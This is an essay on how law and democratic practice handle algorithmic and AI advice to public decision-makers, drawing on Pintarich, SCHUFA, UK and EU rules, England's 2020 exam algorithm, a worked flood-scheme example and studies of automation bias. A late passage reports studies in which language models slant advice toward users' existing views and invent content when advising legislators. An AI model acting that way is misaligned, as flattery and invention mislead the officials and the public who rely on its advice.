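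It is hard to tell from outside whether a decision-maker gave advice great weight or surrendered to it. The housing minister would probably have won if he had written that he had studied the agricultural objection and found it convincing, even if he had thought about it for only five minutes. Because courts rely mostly on documents, they are better at catching a council that openly binds itself to a tool than one that gradually comes to defer to it.

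### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, had filed four years of returns late. In November 2014 his account showed a debt of A$1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. An officer in Hobart discussed the request with both men and then entered some details in a computer template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and that this figure included the interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid in full on the last day. The tax office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part.

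In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, two to one. The majority adopted a test from an earlier immigration case, under which a decision generally needs both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, and thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

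Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a human mind reaches a conclusion before each decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. On that approach, the letter was a decision. The officer was doing his job, and he would have bound the tax office if he had dictated a letter, received a faulty version from the typist and signed it unread. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare, and he worried about the bank, which had lent money relying on a letter that the tax office could now disown.

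The dissent seems more convincing on fairness. The majority's test gives an agency an incentive not to check what its computers send out, because an output that nobody has considered may not bind anyone. But the majority's test also protects people in a way that Kerr's might not, because someone who receives an unlawful computer-generated demand that no official has considered can argue that no decision was made. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

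The majority's test in that case can establish that an elected council made a decision, but not how independently the councillors made it. Fourteen councillors who raise their hands for Riverside meet the test because each has reached a conclusion and expressed it, even if they considered only the tool's ranking.

### What Australia has enacted since

A legislature can remove the doubt by stating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that Australia was doing this before Pintarich and had 46 such provisions in its statutes by 2024. They complain that parliament added them one at a time, many without any safeguards.

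Most concern has centred on a 2026 bill about the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for more than 770,000 people. As introduced, the bill let the head of the scheme's agency use computer programs even for tasks that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The Pintarich majority had looked for a state of mind in a human officer, but the bill would allow a program to supply it. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They contrast it with checking whether someone's name is on a list of citizens, which involves no weighing up. They recommend that discretion generally stay with people unless automating it clearly benefits the person concerned.

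The government described the change more modestly. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026) mentions administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. But the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) notes that the automated actions could include approving some participants' support plans, and that the minister could add others later by legislative instrument, without a new act. A July amendment required the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists Senate changes of 18 August, none of which concerns automation. The Federal Register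 of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) dates the resulting law 20 August.

Australia still has no general statute on automated government decisions, although a royal commission recommended one in 2023 after the Robodebt scandal. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require human oversight and a power to override the computer in high-risk decisions, as described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support it, according to an article reproduced in her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

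### SCHUFA and the score that counted as the decision

European law addresses automated decisions through privacy rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. TLT's *SCHUFA case* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it.

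An organisation cannot always avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting a human at the end of the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

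The court based this on what the bank did in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap between the companies. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their warning that treating the score as mere preparation would create "a risk of circumventing" Article 22. They held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) explains that it therefore applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

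For any tool that only makes recommendations, this reasoning suggests checking how often the people who receive them decide differently, and what happens when they do. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because councillors who accept 99 recommendations out of 100 may have stopped thinking, or the recommendations may be good. To tell which, someone has to look at how the councillors reached their view.

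### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

UK law now addresses human involvement more directly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the Act as also moving from a general prohibition on automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to permission with safeguards. The safeguards let people learn about the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

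The Act does not specify what makes human involvement meaningful. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed this in draft guidance in March 2026, and its consultation closed on 29 May. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the result before it affects anyone. Every decision must be reviewed this way, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work before the system assesses any particular person. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

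Australia's tool for assessing older people's care needs would have failed this test. Brennan and colleagues report that, from 2024, human assessors had to accept the funding result it generated. A person was present at every assessment but had no authority over the outcome. According to Kate Chaney, the government gave way only after a Senate revolt, and assessors can now correct only results that are "clearly incorrect".

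The British and European tests could give different answers. Suppose a bank employee studies every application properly and is free to ignore the score, but refuses nearly everyone who scores badly. This looks like meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft, but under SCHUFA the score may still count as the decision because the refusals follow it so closely. British courts may take account of SCHUFA but need not follow it, since the judgment came after Brexit. The British test seems fairer to a conscientious reviewer, but it is easier to satisfy on paper. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently, which is a separate issue from whether human reviewers catch errors.

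### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

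Article 14 is therefore mainly a rule about design. A system with a clear explanation and an override button could satisfy the article even in an office where nobody ever presses the button. The British test depends on what a person did about a particular decision, which is harder to prove but closer to what Mill End would want to know.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

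Advice to ministers on general policy will mostly fall outside the Act's list of high-risk areas. The list includes hiring, education, policing, migration and access to public benefits. Under justice and democracy, it covers software that helps judges research and apply the law, and software intended to influence elections or how citizens vote. It does not cover software that advises representatives on how to vote or what policy to adopt. A program that helps a judge interpret a housing statute is therefore potentially high-risk, but one that helps a minister decide what the statute should contain is not, even though the minister's choice affects far more people. Other parts of the Act may still apply to a language model used in a ministry, but they do not require the minister to review its output.

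### The flood scheme under these rules

Data protection law also has little bearing on the choice between Riverside and Mill End. The insurance claims behind the forecast may contain personal data, but the council is choosing where to build, not assessing any particular resident. If the council used the same tool to refuse a household's application for a flood-proofing grant, the British safeguards could apply in full, giving that smaller decision stronger legal protection than the £10 million one.

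That leaves the common law, under which the answer depends on the tool's role. If the tool only informs the councillors, they still hold the power the law gave them. The tool may also lawfully recommend a decision if the councillors could refuse it and consider reasons for doing so. Their minutes should show this, because an entry saying only that the tool recommended Riverside and the council therefore approved it would read much like the letter in *Lavender*.

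A rule that the money goes to the higher score would probably be unlawful unless a statute permitted it. The council's best defence would be that the councillors made the decision when they adopted the rule, and the software only applied it. The ICO's draft accepts this reasoning for a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to take. But a forecast is a judgement, not a plain fact like a card's type, and this one comes from a tool that changes every year. Mill End also could not argue for an exception under the rule. Software that opens sluice gates at water levels set by the councillors is much closer to the payment card example, and would probably be lawful if the council had authorised an officer to run it.

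A Mill End resident could ask a court to review the decision, but in England would have to apply promptly and within three months at most, long before the river's behaviour showed that the forecast was false. A court that intervened would normally cancel the decision and tell the council to decide again. It would not itself choose Mill End, and it would be reluctant to second-guess a broad policy choice that the councillors had properly considered.

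Members of parliament are even freer, because English courts cannot question proceedings in Parliament. A member who votes on a bill exactly as a chatbot suggests breaks no rule about delegation, and only colleagues, party and voters can object. For general policy, the law therefore mostly settles who must make the decision and leaves its quality to be judged through political accountability. The law also barely covers choices that someone built into the tool before it reached the representatives, such as measuring flood damage in pounds.

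## Settling the value choices inside a tool before it is used

Before the flood engineer shows the councillors a forecast, the supplier's staff have decided what the tool counts and what it leaves out. Those decisions can put one site ahead of the other. Courts rarely review them, so the councillors have to, preferably before the tool produces a ranking that either side might defend.

Value choices can enter a tool at six points at least.

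| Setting | Possible choice in the flood tool | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent the most damage in total, wherever it falls | Areas with expensive buildings |
| Outcome measured | Count repair bills but not illness or lost wages | Owners more than tenants |
| Weights | Let pounds count for more than homes | Riverside |
| Threshold | Ignore floods less than 20 cm deep | Places that flood rarely but deeply |
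| Data left out | Learn only from insurance claims | Insured households |
| Options never modelled | Compare two flood walls, but not grants to flood-proof homes in both areas | Whoever lives behind the chosen wall |

Setting a threshold can look purely technical even when it involves a value choice. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Canadian system that picks out employment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. Someone presumably had to decide how sure the system must be before it sets a case aside. A loose cut-off clears the queue faster but leaves more people with the wrong benefit. Missing options are even harder to notice, because a councillor who can question a weight on the page may never think of a scheme that nobody included.

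### A weight that picks the winner

Suppose the engineer redraws the Mill End scheme with a lower but longer wall that also takes in a neighbouring estate. Riverside would still avoid £30 million of damage and would protect 100 low-income homes. Mill End would now avoid only £18 million but would protect 600 such homes. To combine pounds and homes, the tool divides each measure by the larger of its two values. Riverside gets 1 for damage and 1/6 for homes, while Mill End gets 0.6 and 1. If w is the weight on damage and 1 − w the weight on homes, the scores are:

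Riverside = w + (1 − w)/6

Mill End = 0.6w + (1 − w)

| Weight on damage (w) | Riverside | Mill End | Implied value of protecting one low-income home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.68 | £12,500 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.72 | £21,400 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.76 | £33,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 | £50,000 |

The order flips when w is about 0.68. Weights of 0.7 and 0.6 both sound like "damage matters more, but homes matter too", and few councillors would have a view on which is right. They could more easily argue about the value per home that a weight implies. Riverside avoids £12 million more damage and Mill End protects 500 more low-income homes, so the schemes tie if protecting one such home is worth £24,000 on top of the repair costs, which the damage figure already includes. A councillor who thinks that sparing a poor family a flood is worth more than that should prefer Mill End.

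The councillors should therefore choose the weight themselves, approve one that an official proposes, or at least see the results for the whole range of weights. If one site came first at every defensible weight, they would not need to agree on a weight.

Dividing by the largest value is also a choice, and it means that adding a low-ranked site can change which site comes first. Suppose a third site would protect 1,200 low-income homes but avoid only £3 million of damage. At w = 0.6 it comes last, with a score of 0.46. But the tool now divides homes by 1,200 instead of 600, which cuts Mill End's score from 0.76 to 0.56 and Riverside's only from 0.67 to 0.63, so Riverside now comes first. A fixed value per home in pounds avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which sites are on the list.

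### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, education secretary Gavin Williamson cancelled that summer's GCSEs and A levels, which students in England usually take at 16 and 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised that socially distanced exams were the best option. According to Ofqual evidence quoted by an MP in Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), the regulator had also warned on 16 March that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to moderate teachers' estimates fairly.

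In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, dated 31 March, Williamson (2020) directed Ofqual to have grades calculated from teachers' judgements and other evidence. The distribution of grades was to follow, as far as possible, "a similar profile to that in previous years". Students could appeal if the process had used the wrong data or applied the method incorrectly, but they could not appeal to overturn teachers' judgement of their ability. Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it was opening a consultation on the principles for standardising grades across schools. Of those who responded, 89% agreed with its aims.

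Under the method described in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers graded and ranked every student in each subject. The model predicted how many of each grade a school should get, using its past results in the subject and any change in how well its students had done in earlier exams. In a large class, the ranking determined who got which grade, and the teachers' grades had no effect. If the model predicted two A grades, the two highest-ranked students got them, and the third got a B even if her teachers had given her an A.

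Past results are a poor guide for small classes, so Ofqual set two thresholds, based on the average (harmonic mean) of a school's current and past numbers of entries in the subject. Students received their teachers' grades if this average was below 5, while only the prediction and the ranking were used if it was above 15. In between, the model blended the two sources, giving them equal influence at 10. Ofqual had tried lower and higher thresholds on 2019 data, with simulated teachers' grades that were somewhat generous. Higher thresholds reduced the reliance on weak statistics but made the final grades more generous. In the simulations, the share of grades at A and above rose by 0.4 percentage points with the lowest pair of thresholds and by 1.5 with the highest.

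That trade-off was political as well as statistical, because small classes are not spread evenly. Under these thresholds, 72% of schools and colleges entering students for Latin counted as small, compared with 8% for psychology. In a statement to MPs that September, Ofqual (2020) acknowledged that the exemption had helped private schools in particular. It had known about this and found no solution, but still preferred standardised grades because they reduced private schools' overall advantage. Ofqual may well have been right, but this was a judgement about which students should benefit, and the minister had not mentioned it in the letter.

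Teachers had set 37.7% of A-level grades at A or A*, and the model cut this share to 27.6%. Tes (2020) reported that the model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%, which means it lowered about 281,000 grades. Most of these changes followed from the minister's goal. He had asked for a distribution like earlier years', and teachers had proposed far more high grades than usual, so any model that met his aim would have disappointed many students, and its design mainly determined which ones.

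Even the measure of accuracy involved a choice. Ofqual reported that in tests on 2019 data, predictions for 51 of 55 A levels were accurate "within plus or minus one grade" for more than 90% of students. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* instead gave the accuracy for exact grades, which ranged from 27% to 68% depending on the subject. For many students the exact-grade figure was the one that mattered, because a university place can depend on a single grade.

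Anger over the A-level results ended the policy within days. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) records its decision to give students the grades their teachers had given them unless the model's grade was higher. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also used statistical models, and all three reissued grades.

Blame then shifted among Ofqual, the algorithm, officials and ministers. The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) had already pointed out that Ofqual devised the model. ITV News' *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020) quotes the prime minister telling pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned, and Jonathan Slater, the department's top civil servant, left early. Williamson kept his post for another year.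 The Institute for Government's *Gavin Williamson should go too* argued that responsibility extended beyond officials, and criticised the "overwhelming emphasis" in Ofqual's remit on preserving the integrity of results.

The model worked exactly as Ofqual intended, so "mutant" was the wrong word for it. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said that the minister had decided to standardise grades and that Ofqual, which could have refused the direction, had implemented the decision. He said that the blame lay "with us collectively". His account seems roughly right, but it leaves out how little the minister appears to have known about how pursuing his goal would affect individuals.

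Jon Coles, who runs the country's largest group of academy schools, had warned Williamson in writing that the model would discard teachers' grades altogether for large classes, and that most schools' results vary too much from year to year to predict accurately. Williamson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had understood these concerns, but that people had not grasped the unfairness to individuals or its scale. According to Tes' *Williamson admits 'many mistakes' made in DfE Covid response* (2025), Coles remembers Williamson replying that Coles might be right but that it was too late to do anything. Williamson does not recall saying this.

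Schools submitted their grades in early June, so by midsummer, while there was still time to act, someone could have shown the minister how many grades would fall, with examples of students who would lose a university place. Ofqual maintains that it kept the department fully informed of the risks and the likely effect on results, but Williamson told the inquiry that ministers received the detailed data only the evening before. Whichever account is right, the public had approved the aims without seeing the consequences. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that where the four nations' regulators tested whether their approach was acceptable, they asked mostly about the process rather than its impact on individuals.

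### Assessments, registers, votes and contracts

An impact assessment requires officials to answer set questions about a tool before they use it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced by the Treasury Board Secretariat in 2019, requires federal agencies to complete one for automated decision systems, covering possible effects on rights, fairness and accountability. This is the right time to ask, and a good form can make officials write down the tool's goal and who might lose by it. But the people who fill it in usually want the tool, and many assessments are never made public. Das and colleagues cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. The directive also mainly concerns administrative decisions about particular people or businesses, so it probably wouldn't cover a model used to compare two flood walls.

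Public registers list the tools a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and in November 2025 Canada released a federal register of 409 systems. Das and colleagues analysed every entry. About 86% of the systems are for the government's own employees. Departments built 43% themselves and got 38% from outside suppliers. Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems.

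The register is much less informative about judgement. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret an output, and many that describe sorting or summarising never mention that the software can be wrong. The border agency's entry for a system that uses 28 collections of personal records to flag high-risk travellers contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a much-criticised tool for processing visa applications, does not appear under that name. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making".

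The study covers what departments wrote about their systems, not how they use them, so some of what is missing from the register may exist in internal documents. Those documents would not help a member of parliament who wanted to know what a system had been set to favour. The study lists no field for a weight, a threshold or the name of whoever approved them, though adding these fields would take little work.

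A vote on the parameters goes further, because it gives the choice to representatives instead of telling them about it afterwards. But representatives may choose the parameters that produce the result they want. In 1941 the US Congress chose between two formulas for sharing out House seats, knowing that the only difference was whether one seat went to Arkansas or Michigan. Democrats expected to win the seat if it went to Arkansas, and the House voted almost entirely along party lines. Councillors who know that the order flips at 0.68 could likewise vote for whichever value gives the order they prefer.

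Voting before anyone has run the forecast would prevent this, but it would repeat the mistake of 2020, when people approved a principle without seeing who would lose. The council could first agree a value per home using made-up schemes, then look at the real results and explain in public if it changed its mind. Even this adds little to a single choice between two sites. If the councillors care only about damage and homes, and 12 of the 23 value a home above £24,000, Mill End would win a direct vote too. A vote on parameters is more useful when the council will apply the same tool hundreds of times, for example to rank households for flood-proofing grants.

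None of this works if the supplier will not let the council see or change the settings, so the council needs to secure that access before it signs the contract, while it has much more to bargain with. The contract should let the engineer rerun the forecast with other weights and find out what data the tool was trained on. Because the supplier retrains the tool every year, the council also needs notice of each new version and a comparison of the old and new results for the same sites. An auditor or a court should be able to see all of this, even if the supplier considers it a trade secret. The council also needs the right to leave with its data, which it can use only if its own staff have the skills to manage without the tool. A small town may be too minor a customer to get such terms, but several councils buying together might get them.

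The value choices in a language model are harder to settle in advance because the model has no single weight for anyone to approve. If the council asked one to recommend a site, the balance between money and homes would depend on its training and the wording of the request. The engineer could still test the model by rewording the request or swapping the names of the two sites and checking whether the recommendation changed. The software behind deliberation platforms also contains choices about how to group opinions.

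### Whether representatives have the skill and time

Expecting councillors and ministers to set parameters can seem unrealistic, because most councillors are part-time and a minister may be in charge of dozens of tools. The exam case partly supports this view. Williamson told the inquiry that all his professional advice on assessment came from Ofqual, which was very clear that its system was right. He thought its board would have resigned if he had scrapped the model.

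But people could understand Coles's objection without knowing statistics. The inquiry's lawyer explained that a school may normally get ten grade 5s, but basing this year's grades on that is unfair on a student who would have done better. Williamson agreed that this was the basic point. He seems to have had enough skill to see the problem, but by then the design was largely settled and the regulator was committed to it. The Office for Statistics Regulation expects whoever commissions a model to understand its assumptions, advise on whether they are acceptable and review at set points whether the model will meet the policy's aim. It doesn't expect ministers to build models themselves.

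Officials can keep the workload down. Most of the tools on Canada's register help staff with tasks such as translating, searching or summarising, and few of them need a minister's attention. For a tool that ranks people or places, the engineer could vary each setting within reasonable limits and bring the councillors only the settings that change which one ranks first. In the flood case, the minimum depth might not matter, while the weight on damage clearly does. Deciding which settings to vary, and how far, gives the engineer some power, so any councillor should be able to ask for another run. Approving the weight doesn't commit the councillors to the result, which they still have to judge as they would any other advice.

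A bigger obstacle may be that representatives would rather not choose. A councillor who votes to value the protection of a poor family's home at £20,000 can expect to see that number on her opponents' leaflets. The tool's weights will imply some value for that protection whether or not she votes on it, but she is safer if the supplier picks them and nobody works out the figure.

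## Making sure advice is weighed and can be rejected

Suppose the councillors have settled what protecting a home is worth, and the engineer's forecast, run on that basis, favours Riverside. A show of hands would probably satisfy a court, but the vote is more than a formality only if the councillors could have refused the advice and some fact or argument would have led them to do so. Suppose a Mill End resident had brought photographs to the meeting of floods that never led to an insurance claim. If 14 councillors would have voted for Riverside whatever the photographs showed, they did not weigh the advice.

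### Meaningful human control

That meeting lacks what philosophers call "meaningful human control," a phrase that comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates for AI in general. The first, tracking, requires the people and the machine together to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and its possible effects.

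Tracking concerns what would have happened if the reasons had been different, as with the photographs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reasons close to an action from more distant ones, and points out that a system can follow the close ones perfectly while missing the others. In the town, the close reason is the instruction to rank two sites by damage avoided and homes protected, and the distant one is to spare people from ruin. A tool trained only on insurance claims can carry out the instruction exactly and still give too little weight to the families with the most to lose, so the councillors have to raise the distant reason at the meeting themselves. The reasons also have to be good. A tool that served one councillor's wish to please the shopkeepers would respond to her motives, but it would not be under meaningful control.

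Tracing seems too weak a requirement for a democracy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in a passage quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), ask for "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person". A data scientist at the supplier could be that person even if none of the 23 councillors understood the tool. For a public decision, the person who understands the tool should at least be someone the council can summon, such as the engineer, and the councillors should know enough to question her.

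### Following advice too readily, or only when it suits

Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. People who show selective adherence follow only the advice that fits their prejudices, which makes this bias harder to spot. The OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to design policy may develop automation bias and selective adherence, and calls for more research.

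In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow algorithms more readily than human experts, and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

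The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Their test for automation bias also only compared deference to algorithms with deference to human experts, so it would not detect a tendency to defer too easily to both equally.

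Later work also suggests that the source of advice matters less than one might expect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines an earlier experiment in which people received equivalent advice labelled as human or AI, and finds that they revised their beliefs in much the same way under either label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) draws its conclusion from messages about policy proposals. Telling councillors that a machine wrote their briefing will probably not make them read it more sceptically, though there may be other good reasons to tell them.

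Advice from a language model is harder to check than a score. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives two reasons. The model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible, and it writes in the same voice about every subject, so its tone gives readers no hint of where the advice is weak.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured how a chatbot's suggestions affected caseworkers. They gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about food stamps, the American food-aid programme. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a suggestion from the chatbot beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere between 53% and 100%.

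The advice helped on average. Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. But wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, particularly on easy questions, where it fell by about two-thirds. The caseworkers also trusted good advice too little. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Both problems probably arose because the caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed did not depend significantly on the chatbot's quality.

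The caseworkers were answering quiz questions with no real client involved, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Results also vary with the task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff with generative AI gave answers that scored 17% higher on a task about understanding documents, but they saw no such gain in data analysis.

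Language models may also make selective adherence easier, because their advice can favour the user's opinion from the start. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants did tasks such as redistributing money and supporting or opposing public policies. In all 30 tasks, the model framed its advice in favour of the participant's initial inclination. If a councillor tells a chatbot that she prefers Riverside and then asks for its view, it may repeat her opinion with better arguments.

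There is little direct evidence about elected politicians. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* focused on government officials, partly because information about politicians is harder to get. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) comes closer by testing six models as advisers on real bills from Romania's parliament. It found that invented content was a greater danger than a consistent political lean, and that the invention depended on how well the training data covered the task. A member who checks a model's advice only for left-wing or right-wing slant may therefore miss claims the model has invented.

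### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many governments respond to these risks by requiring a person to review what the tool produces. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training has reliably fixed this. Second, the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable. A council criticised for buying a doubtful tool can reply that a person always makes the final decision, which also shifts the blame to that person if something goes wrong.

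Green would move the effort to an earlier stage. Before using a tool, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review that case and approve or reject it.

The best evidence against Green's first claim comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the hotline's risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles had only the question and their memory. Reviewers may therefore do better when they know something that the tool does not.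 Flood councillors often have such knowledge, since some of them live beside the river.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies in more theoretical terms that a reviewer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. On this view, many reviewers fail because their employers have not given them these things. That may be true, but it concedes much of Green's point, since a rule that merely requires "a human in the loop" provides none of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, makes a similar argument in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The wrong assumptions it lists include that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

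Green's argument is strongest for officials who check many individual cases. It applies less well to the flood vote because the councillors are making the public decision themselves rather than checking one. If the 23 councillors judged forecasts poorly, the town would have a reason to give them better help, but their vote would still authorise the spending.

### What review does to 100 grants

Suppose the council also uses a tool to assess applications for flood-repair grants, and officials review every result. Suppose too that the tool gets 10 out of 100 applications wrong. If the officials correct half of those errors but wrongly overturn 5% of the 90 correct results, they remove 5 errors and add 4.5 on average. Review then reduces the total only from 10 errors to 9.5.

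In general, if the tool gets a share e of cases wrong, and reviewers correct a share c of the wrong results and overturn a share f of the sound ones, the share of errors left is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the share of the tool's results that are wrong, c is the chance that reviewers overturn a wrong result, and f is the chance that they overturn a sound one. If 10% of results are wrong, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a sound one. The reviewers in the example are ten times as likely, so they barely meet this condition. The table keeps the reviewers' rates the same and varies the tool's error rate.

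| Tool's errors in 100 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 |

With the best tool, the reviewers cause more mistakes than they correct. If a council keeps the same review as its software improves, the review will at some point add mistakes overall, unless the reviewers also get better at choosing what to overturn.

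Some errors may be more serious than others, and a simple count doesn't reflect this. Wrongly refusing a family that cannot afford to replace its boiler is worse than wrongly paying a landlord £500. If most of the 5 corrections help families who were wrongly refused and most of the 4.5 new errors are small overpayments, the review is worth having.

Review may also be worth keeping for answerability, because a family refused a grant then has an official to question. Officials who expect such questions may be less prone to automation bias. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and use more information. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention similar findings and consider them important for decision-makers who are publicly visible or elected.

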